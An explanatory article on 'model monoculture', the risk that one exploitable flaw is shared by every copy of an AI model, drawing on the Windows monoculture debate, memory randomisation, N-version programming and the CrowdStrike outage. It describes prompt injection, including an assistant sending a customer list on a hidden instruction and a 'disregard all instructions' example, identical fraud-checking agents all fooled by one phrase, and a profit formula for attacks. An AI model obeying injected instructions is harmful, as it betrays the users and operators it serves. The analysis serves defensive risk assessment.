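# Model monoculture: one exploitable flaw in every copy of an AI model

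## What the copies of a model share, and the argument from it

In a model monoculture, many users or systems depend on copies of one AI model or on models with the same weaknesses. The term comes from farming and reached AI through an older dispute in computer security over identical software. It fits language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a company trains a model once and then runs a very large number of copies. If someone can profit from an input that makes one copy misbehave, the same input may well work on the rest. Much of the case for taking small AI flaws seriously rests on this, since a weakness that an employer could tolerate in one clerk would be a bigger problem if every clerk had it.

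### Weights, prompts and chance

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Its weights, billions of numbers set during training, determine which probabilities it calculates for a given input. The weights normally stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. A copy is one running instance of the model, and all copies of the same version have the same weights.

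Copies of a model differ in the input they receive. Part of that input is the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator, the business deploying the model, gives it before any user input. The model processes the system prompt in the same calculation as the rest of its input. A bank's assistant and a homework tutor may run on the same weights and behave quite differently because their system prompts differ.

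To produce a reply, the software chooses one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Usually it chooses by sampling, that is, at random according to the probabilities. The temperature setting controls how far the choice departs from the most probable token. In the standard scheme each candidate token i gets a score z_i, and its probability at temperature T is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

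If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the higher-scoring one has an 88% chance of being chosen at a temperature of 1, 98% at 0.5 and 73% at 2. At temperature 0, the software always chooses the top-scoring token.

The scores in the formula depend only on the weights and the text so far, and the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Two copies with the same temperature and the same complete input, including the system prompt, therefore assign the same probability to every possible output. If an input has a 30% chance of producing a harmful reply on one copy, it has a 30% chance on all of them, though the replies they sample may differ.

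Real servers depart from this a little. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes an experiment in which one request, sent 1,000 times to a large Qwen model at temperature 0, produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with one token and eight with another. The replies diverged because of rounding. A server processes requests in batches whose size changes with the load, and batch size affects the order in which the chip adds up numbers. Once the researchers made the results independent of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, measured similar divergences across hardware, software and numerical precision. Noise of this size can change which of two nearly tied tokens a model picks, but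 it should do little against an exploit that succeeds by a wide margin.

### What makes a flaw exploitable

A flaw in a model is exploitable if someone can trigger it deliberately, through what the model reads or through a strategy for dealing with it, and gain by doing so at the expense of the user or operator. Most mistakes models make are not exploitable. An arithmetic error, for example, is exploitable if it occurs whenever an invoice has a certain layout, but not if it occurs at random.

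Some exploitable flaws are security weaknesses. The best known is the one behind prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads and the model follows them. For example, an assistant asked to summarise a supplier's document might find a line in it requesting the customer list, and send the list. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* contrasts language models with a drive-through worker. If a customer orders a burger and then tells the worker to disregard all instructions and hand over the takings, the worker will refuse, but language models do follow requests of this form.

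A predictable habit can be exploitable too, since an opponent can plan around it. A purchasing agent that raises its offer by the same step after every refusal will overpay any seller who knows the step. Training can put such regular habits into a model's weights by accident, as a harmless case shows. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a rise in mentions of goblins and similar creatures to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, in which the reward signal favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, but during training the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in samples without the personality's system prompt. A later model, GPT-5.5, never shipped with the personality and mentioned goblins even more often.

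The third kind is an inconsistent preference. Suppose a shopping assistant recommends whichever of two similar products is listed first, so its choice changes with the order. A seller who secures the top place then gets the recommendation, whatever the product's merits.

### The argument

Set out in steps, the argument from shared weights runs as follows.

1. The flaw lies in the weights.
2. An attacker can search for it on a copy of their own.
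3. What works on the attacker's copy works on other copies.
4. Many copies are within the attacker's reach.
5. Human weaknesses vary more from person to person, so a trick that fools one employee is a poorer guide to the next.

Therefore one discovery exposes the whole population of copies, whereas one successful deception of a person does not expose a whole profession.

Official and research reports now include versions of this argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that widespread reliance on a few models creates single points of failure, so one vulnerability can cause harm in several sectors at once. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) expects many AI agents (models that act through software tools) to run on a few similar models and so to share failure modes and security weaknesses. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques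 for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that a single hostile prompt can trigger every agent in a system at the same time. How strongly the mechanism operates for a given flaw depends on the premises, each of which can fail separately.

Premise 1 is the easiest to get wrong. If the fault lies in one operator's system prompt, it exposes only that operator. The goblin case shows how to check for this by removing the prompt and seeing whether the behaviour remains. The later tests with different prompts and settings apply this check to attacks. They are also relevant to premise 3, because the victim's copy will rarely have the same system prompt as the attacker's.

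Premise 2 holds most fully for open-weight models, which anyone can download. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* observes that people can copy and alter the weights of models they run on their own machines, like any other software file, and that the developer cannot see what happens to them. An attacker can study the weights directly and try unlimited inputs. With a closed model, the attacker has to rent access, can only send inputs and read replies, and risks losing the account if the provider notices. To get around these limits, the attacker can develop an exploit on an open model and try it on the closed one. The tests of transfer between models show how often this works.

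Premise 3 follows from the mathematics only when the inputs match exactly, and even then only a probability of success carries over. The tests of random sampling measure how useful that probability is to an attacker who needs the exploit to work again. The worked example of software packages that models invent combines premises 1 to 3, because an attacker can observe this behavior in their own tests and exploit it elsewhere.

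Premise 5 is at least as much about people as about models. Fraudsters send one script to thousands of people, and some of them pay. The comparison therefore needs evidence on how similar people are in what fools them, which the test comparing copies with people provides. Premise 4 depends largely on market data.

### How many copies one flaw could reach

For the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, Garvey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked with the Bank for International Settlements, the International Monetary Fund and others to survey financial firms and regulators. Among the firms, 76% used models from OpenAI, 57% from Google and 35% from Anthropic. The figures add up to more than 100% because many firms use several suppliers. Each supplier sells several models, so a flaw in one OpenAI model could reach at most 76% of these firms. Among regulators, 43% worried about concentration,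 compared with 28% of firms.

Business customers mostly use one model at a time. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of firms rely on a single model in any given month. Their data came from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, and from Microsoft's cloud service Azure. The share of firms using several models grew from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. This growth adds less variety than it seems to, because most firms with several models still put over 90% of their use on one of them.

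Other figures suggest a more mixed market. Computer Weekly's *Banks reduce reliance on OpenAI as strategies mature* cites data from the benchmarking company Evident showing that OpenAI supplied the technology for a third of AI use cases at the world's 50 largest banks, whereas a year earlier it had supplied half. Demirer and colleagues also found that the leading model usually keeps its place for only a few months. An exploit tied to one version would lose most of its targets in that time, unless the next version inherits the flaw, as happened with the goblin habit over several releases.

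SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys counted 175,108 publicly reachable hosts in 130 countries over 293 days, all running AI models on people's own machines. The owners were unconnected, yet the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 model families ranked first, second and third by every measure the researchers tried. No central operator can switch these copies off or correct them.

### Three quantities that people confuse

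Judging a flaw requires knowing how likely one copy is to fail, to what extent copies fail together, and how much an attacker gains when they do. A high value for one of these implies nothing about the other two.

The usual security test measures only a single model's attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its aim. Ten models could each have a rate of 50% because one input breaks all of them half the time, or because each has weak spots that no other model has. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that distinguishes these cases. They look for the smallest number of different attack inputs that together break a chosen share of a pool of models, and divide it by the number of models in the pool. For breaking all ten models, the result is 0.1 if a single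 input is enough and 1 if every model needs its own.

The measure takes its lowest possible value for identical copies. If M copies always give the same output for the same input, any attack that breaks one breaks them all, so the measure equals 1/M, or one in a million for a million copies. This is true however rare or hard to find such attacks are. The result holds only if outputs are fixed, which the definition assumes but which is not the case when outputs are sampled.

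Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues show in a small experiment how the two quantities can differ. They took 20 varied programs that recognise handwritten digits and trained them further on labels from a single "teacher" program. Afterwards, substantially fewer different attacks were needed to break 85% of the pool, but attacks on single programs did not become noticeably less successful. They conclude that the individual success rate is a poor measure of shared exposure. These image classifiers are much simpler than a chatbot, but the point about measurement does not depend on their size.

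Failing together also undoes the common safeguard of using several checkers. Reid and colleagues imagine a bank that checks transactions for fraud with five agents, all adapted from the same underlying model. If the agents were independent and each missed one fraud in ten, all five would miss only one fraud in 100,000. But in their example, fraudsters find a phrase that the underlying model consistently misreads, so all five agents pass the transaction, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* concludes that adding more agents of the same kind cannot catch a flaw they all share.

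How much an attacker can gain from a flaw is a separate question from how many copies share it. The goblin habit was in every copy of the model but was worth nothing to an attacker. An exploit that works once in a hundred attempts can be profitable if attempts are cheap and the copies can move money. The gain depends largely on what the copies have permission to do. In the SentinelLABS scan, over 48% of hosts advertised the ability to call outside tools, which can include running code or reaching other systems.

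### Common failures with another cause

Many users of AI can lose service at the same moment because of an outage at a provider, a company that runs models on its computers and sells access. Such outages have nothing to do with a model's weights. Demirer and colleagues note that several providers may serve the same model, more than 20 in some cases. When one provider goes down, its customers lose whichever models they were using, while customers of the others carry on with the same weights. A flaw in the weights, by contrast, is present at every provider that serves the model. It is also harder to notice than an outage, because the model keeps answering when the flaw is exploited.

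Bugs in the surrounding software form another group. In November 2025, Expert Insights' *Several Top AI Frameworks Hit By Copy-and-Paste Vulnerability* reported a finding by Avi Lumelsky of Oligo Security about inference engines, the programs that run a model's calculation. An unsafe way of unpacking incoming data, first found in code from Meta, had spread to other companies' engines, apparently because programmers copied code without checking it. This is also a monoculture, but it doesn't depend on the model, since the same engine would be open to attack with any weights loaded.

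| Where the fault lies | Who is exposed together | What ends the exposure |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Users of the model, at every provider | New weights; an added instruction or filter may reduce it |
| One provider's service | Customers of that provider, whatever model they use | Restored service, or a move to another provider |
| Surrounding software | Everyone who runs that software, with any model | A patch |

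People who run models on their own machines often compress them by rounding the weights, and SentinelLABS found one 4-bit format on 48% of hosts. A compressed copy no longer has exactly the weights that the developer released, so it can be unclear whether a fault comes from the original training or from the rounding. SentinelLABS warns of a hypothetical fault in how compressed models handle certain tokens, which could affect a large part of these hosts at once. An investigator can find the source of such a fault by running the same input on the uncompressed weights, and then on the compressed weights with a different inference engine.

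## What computer security learned from identical software

The dispute over identical software began with worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. By 1989, after the Morris worm had spread through the early internet, observers had noticed that it could infect only a few types of machine (Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley, 1997, *Building Diverse Computer Systems*). Mostly specialists discussed the issue until September 2003, when seven of them published a report on Microsoft Windows.

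### The 2003 report on Microsoft

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that Windows endangered society because nearly everyone used it. The paper cited an estimate that Windows held 94% of the US consumer market in 2002. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body that had warned against software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft, published the paper but stated that its seven authors had reached their conclusions independently.

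"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" (2003) argues that an attack on computers can threaten a whole society in only two ways. It can hit something unique and indispensable, such as air traffic control, or it can spread uncontrollably from machine to machine, which the paper calls cascade failure. A country can post guards around a unique target, but not around millions of home and office computers whose owners know little about security. The worms Nimda and Slammer spread quickly among these computers because an attack that worked on one Windows machine worked on the next, so the worms "did not have to guess much about the target computers".

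A backup machine protects against random faults, since two machines rarely break down by chance at the same moment, but a backup with the same flaw falls to the same attack. This is why the five fraud-checking agents that Reid and colleagues imagined fail. Geer and colleagues concluded that only using different kinds of computer could limit a cascade, much as a farmer limits losses by planting more than one crop.

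Uniformity is harmful only if the shared software has a flaw, so the rest of their case concerned the number of flaws in Windows. Windows had four to six times as much code as its competitors. Using the rule of thumb that a program's complexity grows with the square of its length, they estimated that it had 15 to 35 times as many flaws. They had firmer evidence on repairs. Microsoft had issued 39 patches by the middle of September 2003, about one every six days, and few users could keep up. When Slammer struck, the patch for the flaw it used was already six months old. According to Shmatikov's university lecture *Address Space Layout Randomization*, Slammer attacked 75,000 database servers with the same code.

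An early objection was that the authors had blamed the wrong thing. Udell, in *Monoculture on the Potomac*, agreed with the technology site The Register that a monoculture is harmless in principle if its design is sound, because there are then no flaws for uniformity to magnify. Perry Metzger, one of the seven authors, thought the problem was not specific to Microsoft. If every machine on earth ran Apple's Mac OS X, he told Redmond Channel Partner for *Report Microsoft Monopoly Puts Computing at Risk* (2003), "it would be the same problem." The Register's point holds only for a product without serious flaws, while Metzger's requires only that some flaws remain in any large program, whoever writes it.

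Most of the remedies Geer and colleagues proposed were for governments to impose. The boldest was a rule that no operating system could run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or in government. They also wanted Microsoft to publish the specifications for how its programs communicate, so that rivals could build replacements for individual parts, and to offer Office on Linux and Mac OS X with the same features as on Windows. They saw little value in splitting Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company, because that would create two monopolies.

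Dan Geer, the lead author, was chief technology officer of @Stake, a security consultancy that did business with Microsoft. He lost the post within days. Most of the news accounts that Udell collected reported that @Stake fired him, while some reported that he resigned. According to eWeek's *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*, Geer said he lost the job because of the report. Both companies denied that Microsoft had played any part.

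### What variety costs

Geer restated his case later that year in *Monoculture* (2003), a published exchange with Dave Aucsmith in the magazine IEEE Security & Privacy. Aucsmith argued mainly that diversity is expensive. Companies standardise their computers because it makes them cheaper to buy, run and maintain, and a company with several kinds of computer would have to develop its own applications separately for each. Aucsmith also used the biological comparison against Geer. Organisms differ in ways that help them survive disease, but they share much of their basic chemistry because evolution favoured efficient ways of doing each task. Computers likewise vary in their firewalls and antivirus programs but share their interfaces. He added that no airline buys as many types of aircraft as it can in case a design defect grounds one of them.

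In the airline comparison, a shared defect could still ground a whole fleet. Aucsmith claimed that the savings justify the risk, but gave no figures. Business customers reached much the same conclusion. After Slammer disrupted its operations in 2003, Continental Airlines considered running a mixture of systems. Andre Gold, its head of information security, told eWeek (2006) that the company decided against this because each system would need specialised staff. eWeek reported that Windows still had 97% of the desktop market.

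Even organisations that wanted to diversify had few operating systems to choose from. Bradner (2004) estimated in a column that an organisation using ten operating systems with no common code would expose only about a tenth of its machines to any one flaw. But he doubted that anyone could find more than three such systems, so he called the warnings about monoculture "accurate but irrelevant".

Bruce Schneier, one of the report's seven authors, later partly agreed with the critics. In 2006 he told eWeek that the risk had grown since the report. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, still called monoculture dangerous but found three flaws in the argument. First, computers with the same operating system differ in their networks, firewalls, antivirus programs and installed patches. He thought this was one reason why the Storm worm reached only 1 to 10 million of more than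 a billion possible victims. Second, variety spreads expertise thinly, so one system secured by experts may be safer than two maintained by non-experts. Third, two systems give far less protection than the hundreds of potato varieties of South America, and they may even make a network weaker, because an attacker can get in through a flaw in either.

Running a second operating system makes an organisation less likely to lose all its machines at once but more likely to lose some of them. Suppose any one operating system has a 10% chance each year of suffering an exploit that disables every machine running it. An organisation with a single system then has a 10% chance of losing everything. If it divides its machines equally between two systems whose flaws are independent, it has a 19% chance of losing at least half of them but only a 1% chance of losing them all. The average loss is 10% of the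 machines in both cases. The division suits a hospital that must keep some computers running, but not an archive of secrets that a single break-in would expose. The cap that Geer and colleagues proposed would have produced roughly this two-way division, at best.

Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, thought that the common view of monocultures misled people, and recommended a monoculture combined with automated diversity, meaning software that makes otherwise identical copies differ. (Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell, is not the Bruce Schneier of the 2003 report.) Their analysis came out of a workshop in 2007 for the US Air Force, which planned to give all its new desktop computers virtually the same software. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, sets out the findings, which depend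 on the type of attack:

| Type of attack | What it exploits | Effect of a monoculture |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration attack | A mistake by the person who set up the machine | Reduces the risk, because experts can prepare one setup carefully for everyone |
| Technology attack | A flaw in the software itself | Increases the risk, because every machine has the flaw |
| Trust attack | Misplaced trust between machines on a network | Reduces one risk, since in a mixed network the weakest machine can expose the rest |

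The workshop's participants advised the Air Force to go ahead with its standard desktops. They expected attackers to exploit configuration mistakes while these were the easiest way in, then turn to flaws in the shared software once the mistakes were fixed. They thought the Air Force would need automated diversity by then, so they also recommended moving quickly to Windows Vista, which had some built in. The advice depends on their belief that configuration attacks were the most common kind, which they had no data to support.

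### Random differences between copies

In 1997, Forrest and colleagues worked out the principle of automated diversity. The rules of a programming language fix what a program must do but leave many details open, such as where in memory the program keeps its data. In practice, these details were the same on every machine. Attacks often have to rely on them, although a properly written program does not. Forrest and colleagues therefore proposed choosing the details at random for each copy. Users would see no difference, but an attack prepared on one machine would probably fail on another.

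Forrest and colleagues tested the idea on the buffer overflow, then a very common way to break into computers. If a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for an input and doesn't check that the input fits, an input that is too long spills into neighbouring memory, where it can overwrite the record of what the program should do next. To take control this way, an attacker has to know the exact distances in memory. The researchers altered a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, so that it added between 8 and 64 bytes of padding, in steps of 8, to every memory request above a certain size. This stopped a known attack on a Linux printing program. The programs they timed ran at practically the same speed as before, and the padding increased use of the affected memory by an estimated 10–15%.

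Microsoft announced in March 2006 that Vista would use a related method, address space layout randomisation, which places important parts of a program at random positions in memory. Geer told eWeek that he felt "total vindication". Microsoft had kept its monoculture but made the copies less alike. According to Schneider, though, Vista at first randomised only the operating system and not the applications that ran on it. An attack that guesses the wrong position also usually crashes the program, so it interrupts service instead of breaking in, and the Air Force could not always tolerate interruptions either.

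The protection that randomisation gives depends on the number of possible positions. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) tested a version for Linux on 32-bit computers, the usual type at the time. This version used 16 random bits to choose the position that mattered for their attack, which gives 2^16 = 65,536 possibilities. Their test server restarted after each crash with the same memory layout, so an attacker could try positions one by one and expect to find the right one after about half of them, or 32,768 guesses. In ten trials over a local network, the attack took 216 seconds on average, ranging from 29 to 810.

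Shacham and colleagues showed that choosing a new layout after every failed guess helps very little, even though it stops the attacker from ruling out layouts already tried. With n random bits and a fixed layout, the expected number of guesses is (2^n + 1)/2. With a new layout every time, each guess succeeds with probability 1/2^n, and the expected number is 2^n. This roughly doubles the attacker's work, as would adding a single random bit. Each further bit doubles the work again, so the number of bits matters far more than how often the layout changes. The times for 20 and 40 bits below assume the same guessing speed as in the experiment.

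| Random bits | Possible positions | Average guesses, fixed layout | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 32,768 | 216 seconds (measured) |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 524,000 | about 58 minutes |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 550 billion | about 115 years |

Shacham and colleagues judged that 32-bit systems could randomise at most 20 bits while running, and that 64-bit computers, then starting to spread, would have at least 40 bits available. They did not consider guessing that many bits a threat, because somebody would notice the attempts.

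Detecting the shorter attack does not help much. A server that crashes thousands of times in a few minutes is conspicuous, but an administrator needs more than 216 seconds to find the cause. If the server shuts itself down automatically, the attacker has at least caused an outage. An attacker who does not care which machines they break into could instead make one guess at each of a million machines. With 16 random bits, this would break into about 15 of them on average, and no owner would see more than one crash.

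Software makers have been slow to use deliberate variety beyond memory layout. Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026), in *Rising From the Ashes*, give four reasons: changes have to come faster than attackers can adapt, few people have the skills to design them, a scheme made for one system rarely suits another, and it is hard to balance security against speed and compatibility. They expect AI agents to lower these barriers by producing program variants on demand, but do not test this.

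### Programs written separately

Randomisation leaves the flaw in every copy but hides something the attacker needs to know. N-version programming aims instead to give the copies different flaws. Separate programmers write N programs to the same specification, all the programs receive the same input, and the system adopts the majority's answer. The method dates from 1978, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). If each of three programs failed independently on one input in a thousand, at least two would fail together on only about three inputs in a million. People have begun to experiment with the method again now that language models have made it cheap to write many versions. A later section covers voting among the models themselves.

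The calculation depends on independence, which engineers had assumed but nobody had properly tested. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported a large test of it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They used a different set of tests for each program so that the testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

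They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Each run produced 241 results, and a run counted as a failure if any of them was wrong. Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs.

Yet on 1,255 inputs, two or more of the programs failed. If they had failed independently, at their individual failure rates, there would have been about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so a common education at one of them does not explain this. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine program failed on all of them. If those two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been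 less than one.

The published counts also show that variety still reduced failures. A program chosen at random failed on about 702 inputs in a million. In a group of three chosen at random, at least two failed on about 37 in a million, so majority voting removed some 95% of the failures. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about one in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have overestimated the improvement more than thirtyfold.

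Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of these involved two or more programs. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases on a machine with limited precision. Others had overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. The specification did not cause either mistake. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to make mistakes in the same place. They also raised the possibility that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

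The result angered supporters of the method, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and solved a single problem. Most of the students had little professional experience, though the most experienced real-time programmer among them made several of the shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson concluded only that nobody should calculate the benefit of writing several versions as if the versions failed independently, not that the practice is useless. Their conclusion is hard to dispute, because a gap as large as 1,255 against 127 could not arise by chance.

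### A faulty update without an attacker

A monoculture can also fail without an attack. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a routine update for its "sensor", a program that watches for signs of intrusion on the computers of many large organisations. The update crashed Windows machines around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it had affected 8.5 million devices. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the failure grounded flights, took broadcasters off the air and cut people off from healthcare and banking services.

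The outage occurred because the sensor's code supplied 20 inputs where a definition file led the update to expect 21, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024), and none of the tests had triggered the fault. The company says in its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) that no attacker could have exploited the bug. The New Republic's *Why the Tech Industry Refuses to Learn From Disastrous Outages* remarked that the episode reversed the usual monoculture story, since the damage came from the protective software rather than from a weakness that its makers had overlooked.

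Microsoft pointed out that the 8.5 million affected devices were less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was disproportionate because so many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. A product's market share can therefore be a poor guide to how much harm its failure would do. In 2010 Schneier found it reassuring that the Storm worm had reached no more than about 1% of its possible victims, but crashes on a similar share of machines were enough to ground aircraft in 2024.

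The incident also complicates another of Schneier's points, that networks survive worms partly because companies can distribute patches and new virus signatures quickly. CrowdStrike's update travelled by the same kind of route, which can protect or break every machine within hours. A company can lower the risk of breaking them all by updating a small group first and waiting before it updates the rest. Recovery was slower than the failure. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again ten days later.

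### How far a language model resembles an operating system

A widely used language model creates the situation that worried Geer and colleagues, in which a very large number of machines share one flaw. The economics are similar too, because a company that uses one model has to test and learn only one. The workshop's types of attack also apply fairly well to language models. A careless system prompt, or permission to use an unneeded tool, is a configuration mistake, and a single setup prepared by experts would reduce such mistakes. A flaw in the weights is a technology flaw, and standardising on one model makes it worse. When an agent acts on another agent's message without checking it, the weakness lies in the trust between them.

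The comparison is less exact for the attack itself. Slammer's code worked on any unpatched server of the right type, whereas an exploit against a model succeeds only with some probability, because the model samples its replies. The attacker is like someone guessing at a random memory layout, but usually with much better odds. An exploit that works on 1% of attempts needs 100 attempts on average, compared with the 32,768 guesses that Shacham and colleagues needed for their server. Failed attempts may also be harder to notice, since a wrong guess about memory crashes a program, while a failed attempt on a model may produce only an ordinary reply.

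A model also lacks an exact specification. Forrest and colleagues could randomise memory safely because the rules of the programming language specified which details did not matter. A language model has no such rules. Rewording the system prompt, perhaps the nearest equivalent to moving data around in memory, changes the probability of every reply, including the good ones, so the method needs testing for its effect on quality as well as on attacks. The lack of a specification also makes failures harder to count. Knight and Leveson could compare 241 results with those of a reference program, but a customer's question to a chatbot has many acceptable answers, so somebody has to decide which replies count as failures before measuring how often two models fail together.

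AI models differ from ordinary software most in how their flaws are repaired. Knight and Leveson found and corrected all 45 faults in their programs, and CrowdStrike put a check for the missing input into use within eight days. Both could identify the lines of code responsible. OpenAI has explained the goblin habit, but there is no line to delete, because the habit is spread over the model's weights, which no one can read as a programmer reads code. A developer can train the model further and test whether the behaviour has become rarer. Such tests can miss inputs that still trigger it, and the training may introduce new flaws, as Geer and colleagues said of patches to Windows.

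Once better weights exist, a company that runs its own model can replace the old ones for all its customers at once, without the customers having to install anything. People who have downloaded the weights are more like the owners of the servers that Slammer infected, who were still exposed six months after the patch came out because they had not installed it.

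## How to estimate what a shared flaw is worth to an attacker

A flaw shared by every copy of a model can cause losses by accident, as the CrowdStrike bug did, or because someone looks for it and profits from it. These two kinds of loss need separate calculations. The values used in both calculations are illustrative, not measured.

### Failures by accident

Suppose N copies do the same job, and each fails on a given day with probability p. The failure correlation r is 0 if the copies fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Once one copy has failed, the chance that another fails on the same day is p + r(1 − p). With p = 1% and r = 0.1, this is about 11%. The expected share of failing copies is p for any value of r, but the variance of that share, a measure of how widely it swings from day to day, is

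p(1 − p) × [(1 − r)/N + r]

The formula comes from adding up what each copy and each pair of copies contribute to the variance of the number of failures. Each of the N copies contributes p(1 − p). Each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs contributes r × p(1 − p), which measures how much two copies fail together. Dividing the sum by N² gives the variance of the share of copies that fail. As N grows, the contribution of single copies becomes negligible, since there are only N of them. But the number of pairs grows about as fast as N², so their contribution remains, and the variance never falls below r × p(1 − p).

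For 10,000 copies and p = 1%, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance, converted into a number of copies) is as follows.

| Failure correlation r | Expected failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | about 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | about 100 |
| 0.1 | 100 | about 315 |
| 1 | 100 | about 995 |

In the last row, all 10,000 copies fail on one day in 100 and none fail on the other days. At r = 0.1, the share of copies that fail varies as much as it would with only ten independent copies, and raising the number of copies to a million would barely change this.

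Insurers rely on losses averaging out, so correlated losses are a problem for them. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could handle one loss of $400 million but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims. A report covered in Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* describes shared dependence on a few models or suppliers as the hardest AI risk to insure, for the same reason.

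A firm's list of suppliers shows only part of this risk. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes a study by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen. The study distinguishes concentration, where many firms use the same provider or model, from correlation, where apparently separate systems fail alike because they share data or design. Correlation is harder to see because it doesn't appear in any contract. The study is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, so it is evidence of what insurers fear, not of how often such losses occur.

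The correlation between copies' failures, r, does not show how bad the worst day could be. If a hospital runs 10,000 copies, each with a chance p = 1% of failing on a given day, and r = 0.1, then about 1,090 copies might fail on one day in 11, with no failures on other days. Or the copies might fail independently on most days, but all fail on one day in 1,000. The number of failures per day has the same average and nearly the same standard deviation in both cases. A hospital that can manage without 11% of its copies could cope with the first pattern but not the second.

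### From an unlucky input to a chosen one

Copies with identical weights may not fail together, even on the same input, because each copy samples its own reply. If every possible input had a 1% chance of causing a failure, r would be 0. If one input in 100 always caused a failure and the rest never did, r would be 1 on days when all copies received the same input. If one input in 30 caused a failure 30% of the time and the rest never did, the average failure rate would still be 1%, and r would be about 0.29.

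In ordinary use, customers send different inputs, so even identical copies fail more or less independently. But an attacker can find an input that causes failures and send it to every copy, which raises the expected number of failures among 10,000 copies from 100 to 3,000. Correlation between failures doesn't change the expected loss by itself, but an attacker increases that loss if finding a bad input costs less than the input earns.

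### When an attack pays

Attackers who want money must make a profit on average across all their attempts, including the failures, and their costs include finding victims and turning access into money (Herley 2016, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*). Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to its cost. In an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, he argued that scalable attacks reach orders of magnitude more users than attacks that require effort for each user. A shared flaw suits a scalable attack because the attacker has to find it only once.

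Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, value an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the vulnerability and developing the exploit. For copies of a language model, it helps to separate the attempts from the successes:

profit = N(sg − c) − D

An attacker who makes one attempt on each of N copies profits if N(sg − c) exceeds D, where s is the attack success rate, g is the gain from each success, c is the cost of each attempt, and D is the one-off cost of discovering the flaw.

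Suppose D = $50,000, s = 0.3, g = $10 and c = $0.10. Each attempt brings in $3 on average and costs $0.10, leaving $2.90. The attacker breaks even at 50,000 / 2.90, or about 17,200 copies. With 100,000 copies, the attacker has $290,000 left after the cost of the attempts, and subtracting D gives a profit of $240,000.

If sg is less than c, attempts lose money on average, and no number of copies makes the attack worthwhile. Herley cites a market in which criminals paid $100 to $180 per thousand hijacked computers, or 10 to 18 cents each. With gains that small, an attempt in the example would bring in 3 to 5 cents on average and cost 10. A gain of $10 is plausible only if the copies have access to something valuable, such as payments or customer records.

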